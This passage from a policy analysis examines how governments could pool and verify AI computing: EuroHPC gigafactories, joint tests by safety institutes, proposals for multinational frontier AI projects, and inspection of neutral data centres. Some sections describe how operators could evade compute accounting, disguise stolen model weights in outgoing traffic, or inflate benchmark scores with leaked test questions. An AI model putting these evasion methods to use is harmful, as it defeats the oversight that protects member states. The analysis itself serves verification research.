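Public contributors to a gigafactory get good value, since they receive a third of the computing time without paying for electricity or staff. But the audit rule is narrower than for EuroHPC's other supercomputers, where the host's audit procedure covers the access times of users in general. At a gigafactory, the compulsory yearly report covers only the Union's time, which is 17% of the chip-hours, so members might get no regular account of the two-thirds that belong to the companies.

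The public side can veto some decisions. Each gigafactory must have a governance body that includes representatives of the Commission and the states that helped pay for the site. The companies need this body's approval before they change the site's strategic purpose, move critical assets outside the Union, hand control to a new owner, or give access to foreign customers who might threaten the Union's interests. A state that paid nothing gets no seat, but it can see the report on the Union's computing time through EuroHPC's governing board.

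A veto of this kind depends on the companies asking for permission. It wouldn't expose a customer who hid its identity behind a European subsidiary, or a job that the operator had labelled wrongly. The contract for each gigafactory must give the Union "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" to protect its strategic interests, so negotiators could include a right to inspect the companies' records. How much members see will depend on each site's contract, and the companies negotiating it will want to protect their customers' secrets.

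Private ownership also brings back a problem that Intelsat's members had with Comsat, because a company that supplies chips can belong to the group that runs the gigafactory and so help choose its own products. The Council of the European Union requires extra safeguards against conflicts of interest in such cases. The Union may also decide to own nothing and buy its 17% of the computing time in advance. That makes its investment simpler, but as a customer it has to rely on the contract for any information about the rest of the site.

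### Switzerland's uncertain place

Access to EuroHPC depends on politics as well as money. Switzerland was an early member and helped pay for LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. But the 2021 regulation made Swiss membership conditional on joining at least one of the EU programmes that fund EuroHPC, and relations broke down that year when Switzerland abandoned talks on a wider agreement with the EU.

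Under the rules, a former member that had helped pay for one of the earlier machines kept its vote on decisions about that machine, but had no say in EuroHPC's other business. This protection was fairer than Iran's treatment in Eurodif, but it did not extend to new machines, which a country with a strong AI industry would want most.

Swiss universities regained access to EU research programmes in January 2025, the month before Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised a "CERN for AI". In November, Switzerland and the EU signed an agreement covering Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme, which both fund EuroHPC. That appears to satisfy the condition in the 2021 rules. But Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* reported that the Commission considered the reference to CERN symbolic. A spokeswoman said the initiative was normally aimed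 at EU countries.

The 2026 regulation leaves Swiss participation undecided. Switzerland can't host a gigafactory, because the sites must be in EU countries. Swiss companies may be able to join the groups that build them, but each call can limit participation to specified countries, and the Union can exclude outsiders to protect its security. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, told Swissinfo that Swiss access would depend solely on political choices. Switzerland can wait because it has its own supercomputer, which ranked seventh in the world in early 2025. A country without one would have more to lose from a dispute unrelated to AI.

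### Joint tests by government AI institutes

Government AI institutes share far less than EuroHPC does. Ten governments and the European Commission would make a natural group for pooling safety research. Most of the relevant bodies have worked together since November 2024 in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its original members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

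Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have mainly pooled test questions, methods and staff time. In the first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had published. They found that small differences in how each team set up a test could change the results. In a second exercise, institutes tested two more downloadable models in ten languages, using thousands of newly translated prompts to see whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in languages such as Swahili and Telugu. A third exercise, whose results were published in July 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

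These exercises let members check one another easily, because two institutes can run the same test on the same model and compare their scores. There is also little to divert, since each institute can use its own computers and anyone can download the models. The test questions are the most sensitive shared resource. If an institute passed them to a company at home before a test, the company could train its model on the answers and inflate its score. Other members might suspect this if the model did much worse on new questions of the same kind. Tests of unreleased models would be harder to share, since the institutes would need access that companies may not want to give to foreign governments.

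### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He presented it as a way to coordinate fragmented rules and help developing countries benefit from AI, and said China was willing to share its experience and products. The organization could eventually pool resources, for example if members jointly funded a computing centre or trained staff together.

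The original proposal did not commit members to contribute any particular amount of money, computing time or data, so members had nothing substantial to verify. If China supplied most of the equipment, the arrangement would be closer to a transfer than a pool, and recipients would want to know whether China could cut them off or see their data. They could find this out through a shared headquarters only if members also agreed to open the relevant computers and records to one another.

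## Proposals for a joint frontier AI project

China's proposal for an international organization did not specify any chips or money that members would have to contribute. Since 2023, researchers have published several more specific designs for a joint project at or near the frontier. Bostrom (2025) wrote in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that, as of August 2025, he knew of no frontier AI project run by an international organization or, at least publicly, by any national government. The designs therefore remain proposals, and most cover who would pay and vote in much more detail than what members could check.

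### What each project would pool

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contains two early designs. One of them, the AI Safety Project, would pool compute, engineers and leading researchers to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. Its most sensitive resource, the models it studied, would belong to companies. Ho and colleagues warn that participants might copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or learn enough to build another one. They would limit this risk by restricting membership and giving researchers only the access their work requires. Researchers can often test a model for dangerous abilities over a network. Studying its inner workings requires the weights, but an older and less sensitive model may be good enough.

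The Frontier AI Collaborative proposed by Ho and colleagues would use money from member states and development programmes to buy or build AI for countries that companies serve badly. They compare it to Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries, and to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. The Collaborative could also offer access to its models as a reward for accepting safety rules, or use them to repair weaknesses in power grids and other vital systems. Because such models could also help attackers, they suggest excluding states likely to use AI in non-peaceful ways.

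*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes Yoshua Bengio, proposes a project without the United States or China. It is meant for "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing capacity, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Such a country can depend on American or Chinese models, whose owners might cut off access, or use less AI and fall behind. The partners would pool computing centres, staff and specialised data, and share the cost of having experts label the data.

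Their cost projections start from 2025 estimates and assume that the price of a leading training run multiplies by 2.4 each year and the price of a leading computing cluster by 1.9.

| Projected cost, in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| One leading cluster | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

Abecassis and colleagues caution that the method has significant limitations. A leading company may also run several such projects a year, so the annual bill would be higher.

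The bridge powers start with far less computing power than China or the United States. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The blueprint projects that five European gigafactories will add at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. However, the EU's 2026 regulation sets no such number, and companies may own most of each site. If public bodies get 34% of the computing time, five sites of that size would give them the equivalent of 170,000 chips. Counting each new chip as one H100, this would bring the partners' total to 249,000, slightly more than China had in October 2025.

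The argument from talent is also probably weaker than it looks. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count would include a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California and may not want to leave.

Two other proposals would include the United States. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading AI companies. His main model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allies contribute at different levels and receive different amounts of technology. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could help supply chips, Britain and Canada could provide researchers, and France could provide cheap electricity.

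William MacAskill develops his proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He describes it as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but he has drafted a treaty in plain English. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which help make advanced chips. Governments and companies would buy shares in the project, which would pay one or more AI companies to do the work.

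### What members would be allowed to know

The five designs provide for the following kinds of access.

| Project | Information for members | Audit of the project | Members' own staff on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Published safety findings; restricted details of models | None specified | Recruits leading experts; governments get no right to post their own |
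| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Enough to understand the risks of its models | None specified | None specified |
| Bridge-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Research findings "could be regularly shared" | None specified | Pools researchers; governments get no right to post their own |
| US-led partnership (Belfield) | Timing, length, computing power and data of each frontier training run | A separate international agency could oversee it | None specified; US agencies run security |
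| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | A board seat for countries with more than 1% of the investment | None specified | None specified |

Belfield makes the strongest claims about what participants would be told. He argues that a joint project would have to tell them when a frontier training run would start and what it would use, which would make a run harder to hide than in a national project. They would also see risk assessments from before the run and test results from before the model's release. This is a reasonable prediction about how partners work together, but participants would have no right to the information. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and consult its allies without giving them a vote. An ally that didn't get the information could complain or withdraw.

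MacAskill's draft treaty borrows Intelsat's weighted voting but leaves out Intelsat's yearly audit and its investors' right to inspect the books, even though the project might spend a trillion dollars on one training run by the end of the decade. The draft also gives founders no right to send engineers to the company doing the work, so the company could have as large an information advantage as Comsat had in the 1960s.

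The bridge-power blueprint also says little on this point, even though Ben Harack, who led the Oxford report, contributed to it. It calls for "member state oversight" but leaves the founders to decide how that would work. A short memo need not contain an audit clause, and negotiators could copy one from ITER. But the Oxford report argues that joint institutions inform their members "by design", and most of the designs so far do not provide for this.

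Strict security would make some of these omissions harder to fix. Belfield writes that many secret government sites require staff to be citizens, or even to have been born in the country, and to work in windowless rooms without their phones. If the United States applied such rules to the joint data centre, few allied engineers might be allowed in. The project would then lose the informal checks that come from having staff from several countries. A safety project that kept its researchers in separate compartments would lose them too.

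### Projects that leave members free to build elsewhere

Under the bridge-power blueprint, members could keep their own AI programmes, and their companies would adapt the jointly trained models for particular industries. Each member could use its other data centres as it chose, so the partners would only have to check what each had contributed and received.

If members received the weights, models would leave the joint sites, and a ministry could retrain a general model for weapons. The blueprint lists stronger military capabilities among the benefits of membership, so such retraining might not count as diversion unless the founders agreed on limits. Belfield's partnership might also send weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country. He recognises that somebody would then have to monitor the recipients for copying and dangerous retraining, as the IAEA monitors fuel at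 power stations.

An exclusive project needs much wider checks. MacAskill wants members to stop training frontier models outside the project, so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. Under his draft treaty, a member would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and would have to accept oversight showing that the new model couldn't automate much AI research. Countries outside the project that exceeded the limit without permission would be shut out of trade in AI.

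The limit is high enough to make some violations conspicuous. At 400 trillion operations a second, the speed assumed earlier for the chips in JUPITER, the time needed is

10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds ≈ 694 million chip-hours

A secret data centre with 100,000 chips would have to run for about 290 days and would need a great deal of electricity. Harack and colleagues think states can broadly track one another's investments in chips and power without anyone's cooperation.

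This advantage would fade quickly. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, after two years 10,000 chips could train an equally capable model in the same 290 days, and after four years 1,000 chips could do it. MacAskill would let the project change the limit, but lowering it would bring many more ordinary data centres under inspection.

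A cheating government could also divide training among several sites. Belfield cites an experiment in which this made training a small model 1.7 to 2.3 times slower, a delay that a patient government might accept. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that distributed training will become almost as efficient as training in one place. In that case, inspectors would have to cover small data centres too.

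Pooling doesn't reveal this work, because even complete records of a joint data centre don't include jobs run in another one. An exclusive project depends on regulating computing outside the project, which the Oxford report rates as unverifiable today. The report's rating for ordinary pooling therefore doesn't apply to MacAskill's plan as a whole.

Belfield proposes reaching exclusivity more gradually, by controlling the supply of chips. Manufacturers would sell the newest chips first to the partnership, and perhaps eventually only to it. Once the partnership had trained its model, it could pass the chips on to licensed users. Tracking chip sales is easier than finding out what the chips have computed. But the method works only while the partners control nearly all production, and it doesn't cover chips that people already own.

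China is the hardest case for an exclusive project. Belfield thinks that including it would be neither feasible nor desirable, because of the risk of espionage. MacAskill would invite China to join later, and leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make that more likely. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Such talks may help them understand risks or handle an accident, but they don't pool chips, money or staff, and would be a step towards doing so only if both governments decided to make them one.

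### What happens to the resources kept at home

A joint project can increase a member's military computing power even if no chips are diverted from the project. Suppose a state has 50,000 chips, with 30,000 used for medical and scientific research and 20,000 used by its armed forces. It gives 15,000 of the research chips to a joint project, whose model is so useful that the state can close its own research programme. The state can then move its remaining 15,000 research chips to the armed forces, which would have 35,000 chips, an increase of 75%. Auditors would still correctly report that the joint project had used its own chips only for medicine and science.

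Harack and colleagues reply that pooling can make a state's claims about its remaining resources easier to verify. This is true of the resources that other states know about. If a state has declared 100,000 chips and moves 80,000 of them to a shared site, inspectors only have to check how it uses the 20,000 left at home. In the earlier example, the other members could at least ask the state to explain how it uses the 35,000 chips they know it has left.

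It is less true of hidden chips. Suppose that other governments estimate the state's total from sales records, with a standard deviation of 5,000 chips. They can count the 80,000 in the pool exactly, but this doesn't improve their estimate of the total. With the same error rates as for the nuclear plant, the smallest number of hidden chips they could detect is

3.29 × 5,000 = 16,450 chips

The result is the same whether the state pools 80,000 chips or none. Members would learn more about hidden chips from better sales records than from larger contributions.

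Belfield also argues that as investment in the partnership grows, a participant becomes less likely to be able to afford a secret project of similar size. That should hold for most of the allies, and perhaps even for the United States if the joint clusters cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But a secret project wouldn't need to be as large, because a government that had learned the joint project's methods could avoid its failed experiments, and one that had copied the weights could skip most of the training.

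### One project, and one dominant member

Critics of a joint developer worry that it would concentrate too much power. Belfield accepts that his proposed partnership could reduce the number of Western frontier projects from perhaps four to one, with less variety and more bureaucracy. He replies that rising costs are already pushing smaller developers out. He also expects several governments to restrain one another, and wants oversight by Congress and the courts. MacAskill similarly hopes that the members of a coalition of democracies would demand safeguards, because each would fear being overpowered by the others. Concentration of power is still among his main reservations about the idea.

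The safeguards in his own draft would constrain the largest member less than they appear to.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Votes are proportional to equity, and most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. According to MacAskill's summary, major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. At least five other founders would therefore have to agree with the United States. The draft treaty mentions only the requirement for two-thirds of the votes.

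The difference could be decisive, because companies that buy shares get no vote. If companies bought all the shares on sale and the project counted only countries' votes, the American share of the vote would be 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%. The United States could then make even the major decisions alone, including choosing the company that develops the model, setting limits on the model's values, and amending the treaty that protects everyone else.

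MacAskill therefore adds physical and technical protections. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. These measures could make a seizure less rewarding. However, the draft doesn't specify whether one government could use a switch on its own, which would allow a single discontented member to halt the project.

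Another limit of these protections is that a founder can refuse to unlock the weights for a purpose it dislikes only if it knows the purpose. Once six founders have agreed to unlock the weights for ordinary use, a member would need some other way to notice that the company was also using the model for secret work.

MacAskill defends the American majority as necessary for American participation, and thinks the United States would otherwise probably develop AGI alone. In negotiations, the allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI, or build a competing project. Belfield regards a project without the United States as the allies' second-best option, partly because the Asian allies rely on American military protection. The allies have the most leverage before they sign, so they should insist on audits and staff access then.

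### Slow treaties and leaks

Bostrom doubts that governments could set up a joint project in time. Treaties take years, and he thinks it is unclear whether the project could keep pace with a company. Supporters have tried to allow for this. MacAskill would begin with a small group and an interim treaty, which would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. Belfield expects companies to have ordered the current generation of chips before governments can agree, so he would have governments commit to buying the next generation. They would start with a pilot and decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster.

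The bridge-power blueprint would give appointed managers considerable freedom, to avoid long negotiations over every decision. ITER's experience with consensus decision-making supports this approach, but its members also suffered from managers who suppressed bad news. Governments could let managers act quickly and still give auditors permanent access to the managers' records, since auditors can read the logs without delaying decisions about training runs.

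Leaks are a harder problem. Bostrom points out that staff would come from many countries, perhaps with diplomatic protection. Belfield replies that the United States already shares intelligence and sensitive military technology with its allies. He would put the clusters on American territory under American security. This should make theft by China harder, but the allies would depend on the United States for most of what they knew about the project.

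He mentions Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British physicist who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project, and notes that several of the other Soviet spies were Americans. A purely national project would therefore not be safe from leaks either. Spies could enter a joint project through more governments, but it would have fewer secrets to steal if it published its safety research and gave only a small group access to the weights.

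### Buying shares instead

Bostrom suggests foreigners could invest in the companies that already build AI. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and governments, pension funds and private citizens around the world would own much of the stock. Rivals would then have a financial reason to let the companies succeed. The arrangement could start quickly because it uses existing company law, and private investors could pay for much of it.

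Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than nationalisation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for a project that divides its benefits equally among Americans only. But the nine founding countries of MacAskill's project have a little over 9% of the world's population. By the same method, a project that divided its benefits equally among their citizens would score about 0.91, so share ownership would lose its advantage on this measure.

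Owning shares also doesn't guarantee control. In one version, founders' shares carry more votes than ordinary shares, and Bostrom uses 1,000 votes to one as an illustration. At that ratio, someone with 1% of the stock, all in founders' shares, would have 91% of the votes if everyone else held ordinary shares. Foreign investors might also collect dividends but be unable to use the best models, because the host government could restrict exports for security reasons. Bostrom acknowledges this risk and accepts that rivals might continue their own programmes.

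He also sees some advantages in an international project. Other governments may consider it more legitimate, could avoid paying American tax on their share of the profits, and might be more willing to give up their national programmes for it than for an American company.

A company listed on an ordinary stock exchange would give its shareholders audited accounts, which is more than MacAskill's draft provides for. But Bostrom worries that American disclosure rules could reveal valuable information to competitors, and suggests listing in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda, where there are fewer obligations. He also considers placing representatives of the host government inside the company, as the US already does in defence contractors' factories. Foreign shareholders would have no equivalent right, and American security reviews can limit both their votes and the information they receive. Even a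 foreign government that owned a fifth of the company could therefore depend on the US government for information about how the company's computers were being used.

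## Checking a shared AI data centre

Members of a joint project would depend less on one government's word if the project's computers stood in a neutral country, behind doors that no member could open alone. Harack and colleagues call such a site a neutral data centre. They mainly have in mind a small facility where rival states could test each other's models without seeing them, but they also suggest moving large amounts of computing there to train and run AI. A joint project could use this larger version.

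They think construction could plausibly start immediately. They rate pooling as verifiable today, but they say the main technical barriers to such a site are security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

### Getting in, and inspecting what is there

A third country or an international institution would run the neutral data centre, and in normal operation nothing would enter or leave unless both sides agreed. Even replacing a broken chip would require a formal procedure. Inspectors from both sides might compare the new chip with the agreed specification, watch a technician install it, and destroy the old one so that nobody could carry data out on it.

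The inspectors would be busiest at the start, comparing the building with its plans and checking how the machines were connected. After that, they could rely mostly on cameras and sensors for sound, heat and movement. They would return when the operator wanted to change the equipment or a member raised a suspicion, and also at random times. Converting an existing building might be quicker than constructing a new one, but checking all of it could use up some of the time saved.

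Harack and colleagues argue that most of this monitoring reveals nothing about what the chips are calculating, so members would give up little secrecy. That is true of a camera pointed at a sealed rack but less true of an electricity meter, because readings taken a thousand times a second can leak data from a running model. Combined or averaged readings are much safer but give inspectors less information, so members would have to negotiate even how often a meter takes a reading.

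Both sides could also read a program before it runs. Harack and colleagues suggest either developing the checking software and devices jointly or publishing them in full, with cash rewards for outsiders who find flaws. American and Soviet technical teams did similar work during the Cold War, when they developed and tested nuclear verification equipment together.

The AI chips are harder to check. Nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it. Inspectors could take apart a random sample, but they would need to compare it with the original design, which the manufacturer guards closely. In a project that included both the United States and China, one side's companies might well have designed the chips. Harack and colleagues therefore propose using chips that the members don't fully trust for the main computing, and surrounding them with simpler monitoring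 devices that both sides could inspect or manufacture together.

### Choosing a host and preparing for a seizure

Harack and colleagues would put the neutral data centre in a state not strongly aligned with either side. That state could still seize the building, however many foreign guards protected it, so members would want it to gain as little as possible from doing so.

Each side might keep the right to wipe or even destroy every device with a memory, without asking the other. Members could also use hardware that works at full capacity only while it receives licences, which are coded messages that expire after a set time. If the members stopped sending them, the host's chips would soon become slow or useless. Many nuclear weapons have locks that similarly prevent unauthorised use.

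Members can wipe the machines to protect the model and use licences to protect the computing power. But a member that can wipe the machines on its own could destroy everyone's work in a quarrel or by mistake. Encrypted backups in other countries would limit the damage. The wiping system would also have to work after the host had cut the power and communication lines, which is when members would need it most.

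A member that broke the agreement might be unable to take back its own chips, and Harack and colleagues see this as an advantage. Suppose two states have 200,000 chips each and put 50,000 of them in the neutral data centre. A state that left without its chips would lose a quarter of its computing power. The two could increase their shares in step as trust grew, so that each would lose more by leaving.

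The members would also have a lot of money at stake. The 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each, the price that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses for an Nvidia H100. But the chips would lose value within a few years, so the deterrent would fade unless the members kept adding new ones. And a state that had secretly copied the joint model would lose only the hardware if it left.

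A host that can shut down both sides' computers has some power over both sides. Harack and colleagues suggest using several neutral sites in different countries, so that no host could win concessions by threatening a shutdown. Spreading out the chips would make a single seizure less damaging, but it would also make large training runs harder to organise.

### Accounting for chips and computing time

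Equipment is the easiest thing to check. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras immediately if governments let them in (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Both authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. Chips often break, so the records would have to show what happened to each missing chip.

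For computing time, members could draw up a balance like the one that nuclear inspectors use for plutonium:

available capacity = recorded jobs + idle time + maintenance + unexplained remainder

Suppose a joint site has 100,000 chips and the members check it every 90 days. Its capacity between checks is 100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million chip-hours, and the balance might look like this.

| Entry | Chip-hours | Share |
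|---|---|---|
| Recorded jobs | 183.6 million | 85% |
| Idle time | 10.8 million | 5% |
| Maintenance | 10.8 million | 5% |
| Unexplained remainder | 10.8 million | 5% |

What the remainder could do depends on the speed of the chips. Assume that each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and that a real job achieves 40% of this. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so if every chip worked the whole time, the site could perform

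100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

Five per cent of that is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A remainder that seems negligible would therefore be almost enough for a training run of that size, and with today's better training methods, such a run could produce a model more capable than GPT-4.

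This is close to the worst case because it assumes that someone could use all the unexplained hours together, as if 5,000 chips were free for the whole 90 days. Short gaps between jobs on different machines would be much less useful. Members should therefore check where and when the missing hours occurred, as well as how many there were.

The balance is also only as good as the log of recorded jobs. On CERN's computing grid, the sites mostly report their own work. Members of an AI project could attach meters to the racks, which would expose a chip that was drawing full power while the log described it as idle. It is harder to find out whether a job really needed all the hours that the log gives it. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating this from the size of the job:

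chip-hours needed = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × efficiency)

A declared training run of 10²⁶ operations on the same chips needs 69 million chip-hours at 40% efficiency and 56 million at 50%. The difference of about 14 million is more than the unexplained remainder in the table. Baker and colleagues report that efficiency can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work and the hardware, and that training runs commonly reach around 50%. Inspectors who can't tell whether a job should have run at 40% or 50% can't be sure that the log is accurate, even if every hour in it appears to be accounted for.

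They could narrow the range by running similar jobs themselves, or by comparing a job's power use with the pattern they expect. Even so, Baker and colleagues think measurements from outside the chips are best suited to agreements in which a small undeclared share would not be a major concern.

Checks on a shared data centre could miss many misuses of a finished model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. If a single rack of 72 chips is enough, someone could run the model continuously for a forbidden purpose with 0.07% of the site's capacity. Baker and colleagues warn that use on this scale could fall within the margin of error and go undetected.

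### Finding out what a job did

Even a perfect balance would show only how much computing people did, not what it was for. Finding weaknesses in software so that its owner can repair them may take a model exactly as many operations as finding them for an attack.

Members could repeat parts of the recorded work to check that the log describes it correctly. Baker and colleagues propose choosing random stretches of a job and running them again on computers that both sides trust. If a stretch gives nearly the same result, the record is probably accurate. If a share *f* of the recorded stretches is false and inspectors repeat *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

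1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% are false, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding one. If only 0.1% are false, it takes about 3,000.

These figures assume that a check always exposes a false record, but two honest runs can differ slightly because of random behaviour in the hardware. Baker and colleagues cite training experiments in which these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating, but they acknowledge that someone might design false records to pass. Repeating jobs also requires a set of computers that neither side can tamper with, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to achieve.

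Once members know which program ran, they still have to decide whether it broke their agreement. Baker and colleagues point out that technical rules, such as a limit on operations or a maximum score on a test, may not capture what worries governments. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an informal digest of Scher and Thiergart's report from March 2026, AI models' abilities are still growing faster than anyone's ability to test them.

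Internet access would make checking harder still. Harack and colleagues say that their scheme can't by itself verify work in which a model uses outside tools, because the model can send data out and bring new data in. A joint project that only trained models could avoid this problem by keeping them offline. But if the project offered its members AI agents, which search the web and operate other software, the scheme alone couldn't verify a large part of its work.

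Members could avoid some of these difficulties by opening the code and logs to one another, since Scher and Thiergart stress that greater access can often replace technology that isn't ready. But if the model is valuable, each person with that access is another who could copy it.

### What confidential computing and signed records add

Confidential computing is meant to let members check a model without exposing its weights or their own tests. Suppose one member has secret questions that test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The member doesn't want the project's engineers to see the questions, and the engineers don't want the member to see the weights. Each side encrypts its data and releases it only to a program that both have read, running on a particular chip. The chip keeps the data hidden, even from the people who operate the machine, and returns the result,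 perhaps only "pass" or "fail", with a digital signature confirming that the approved program produced it.

The same hardware could sign records of ordinary jobs. A signed record might confirm that a particular program and set of training data produced a particular model, identifying each by a short code calculated from its file. Changing a file would change its code, so members could later check that the project had used the data it showed them.

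Signatures make records hard to alter, but an operator could still leave some out. Baker and colleagues therefore want chips that start only with approved basic software, which would make them record every job. They outline how this might work, but so far developers have built and published only a limited version of signed records.

Confidential computing itself is further along. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. The pilot is good evidence that the method can work between willing partners, but much weaker evidence about whether the hardware could withstand a government determined to break in.

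There are reasons to doubt that it could. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the version on its H100 chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Baker and colleagues describe a mixed record for security hardware in general. In 2020, for example, researchers including a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component made by Intel. Intel also reported that in 2024 people found 55 weaknesses in security technologies of this type made by Intel and its competitor AMD. The count may be high partly because people are looking harder, but some flaws are built into the chip, and software updates cannot fix them.

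A neutral data centre would reduce this danger, because guards from both sides could keep attackers away from the machines. Flawed chips would also be cheaper to replace. Replacing 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion, compared with $120 billion for the four million in Baker and colleagues' example of a worldwide replacement. But the guards can't protect the members from a weakness that the manufacturer or its government built in deliberately.

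### How soon the tools could be ready

The studies agree on most of the tools but differ on which to rely on. Harack and colleagues hope to rely heavily on confidential computing, because it already exists, and on devices that record traffic between machines. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks: features inside the chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors for power and similar signals, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think features inside chips could eventually give the clearest view, but that separate devices would be easier to secure. The most powerful network devices would still require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment around the chips.

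Researchers also differ in how optimistic they are. Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious work could make it possible to verify rules on computing in data centres. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every difficulty they identified, but they expect cheats to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart think the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research, but that developers could probably design and test one kind of monitoring device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

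This agreement would be stronger evidence if the three studies were independent. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage contributed both to that report and to the paper by Baker and colleagues. All three also rely mainly on designs and small experiments, since nobody has tested the full system in a working data centre against a government trying to defeat it.

There is little sign that the technology had changed much by early 2026. MIRI still expected basic versions of the tools for secure testing "soon" and still doubted that existing chips could resist a well-equipped state. But it was summarising a 2024 report and ran no new tests, so the technology may have improved since then.

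### Why a balance can't detect copied weights

If a joint model has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, its weights take up one terabyte and fit on a small drive. Someone could copy them in 80 seconds over a line that carries 100 gigabits a second.

Accounts of computing time would not show that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original would still be in place and copying a file hardly uses the AI chips. Urenco's uranium accounts were likewise unaffected when Khan copied its centrifuge designs. The owners couldn't count on a stolen model to refuse dangerous requests, since MIRI says that no known defence stops a determined attacker who has the weights from getting around a model's built-in rules.

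Members would therefore have to prevent the copying. Harack and colleagues describe several kinds of barrier around a data centre. The strictest is to have no outside connection, so people must carry encrypted files in and out. Another is to record everything that crosses the boundary. But inspectors who see all the outgoing data may still miss stolen weights, because a thief could disguise them as something else.

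Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model's weights because the weights are so large. Suppose the site answers questions for many users and sends out 4 million bytes of text a second. If a thief could disguise stolen data as 1% of that traffic, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 290 days. At a research site with a hundredth of the traffic, it would take about 79 years. Limits would therefore protect a small research project much better than a popular service. They wouldn't prevent users from training an imitation on the model's answers.

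Scher and Thiergart suggest a related limit on the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal connections but only a slow one to the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough for the chips to answer questions in text, but too slow for them to contribute efficiently to a large training run elsewhere.

### Dividing the key among members

Members could also make sure a stolen file is unreadable. In the scheme Harack and colleagues describe, the hardware encrypts outgoing data with one key from each side, so nobody can read it until both sides cooperate.

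With more members, this would give each of them a veto, and losing one key could make the model unusable. A method called secret sharing avoids this by letting any group of a chosen size recover the key. Suppose the key is 7, and three members want any two of them to be able to recover it. Each member receives one point on the line y = 7 + 3x: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two members can combine their points to draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One member alone can't do this, because many different lines pass through a single point. Real systems use much larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key.

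A curve that takes six points to determine would do the same for any six of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan. The members would have to create the key jointly, because anyone who created it alone would know it.

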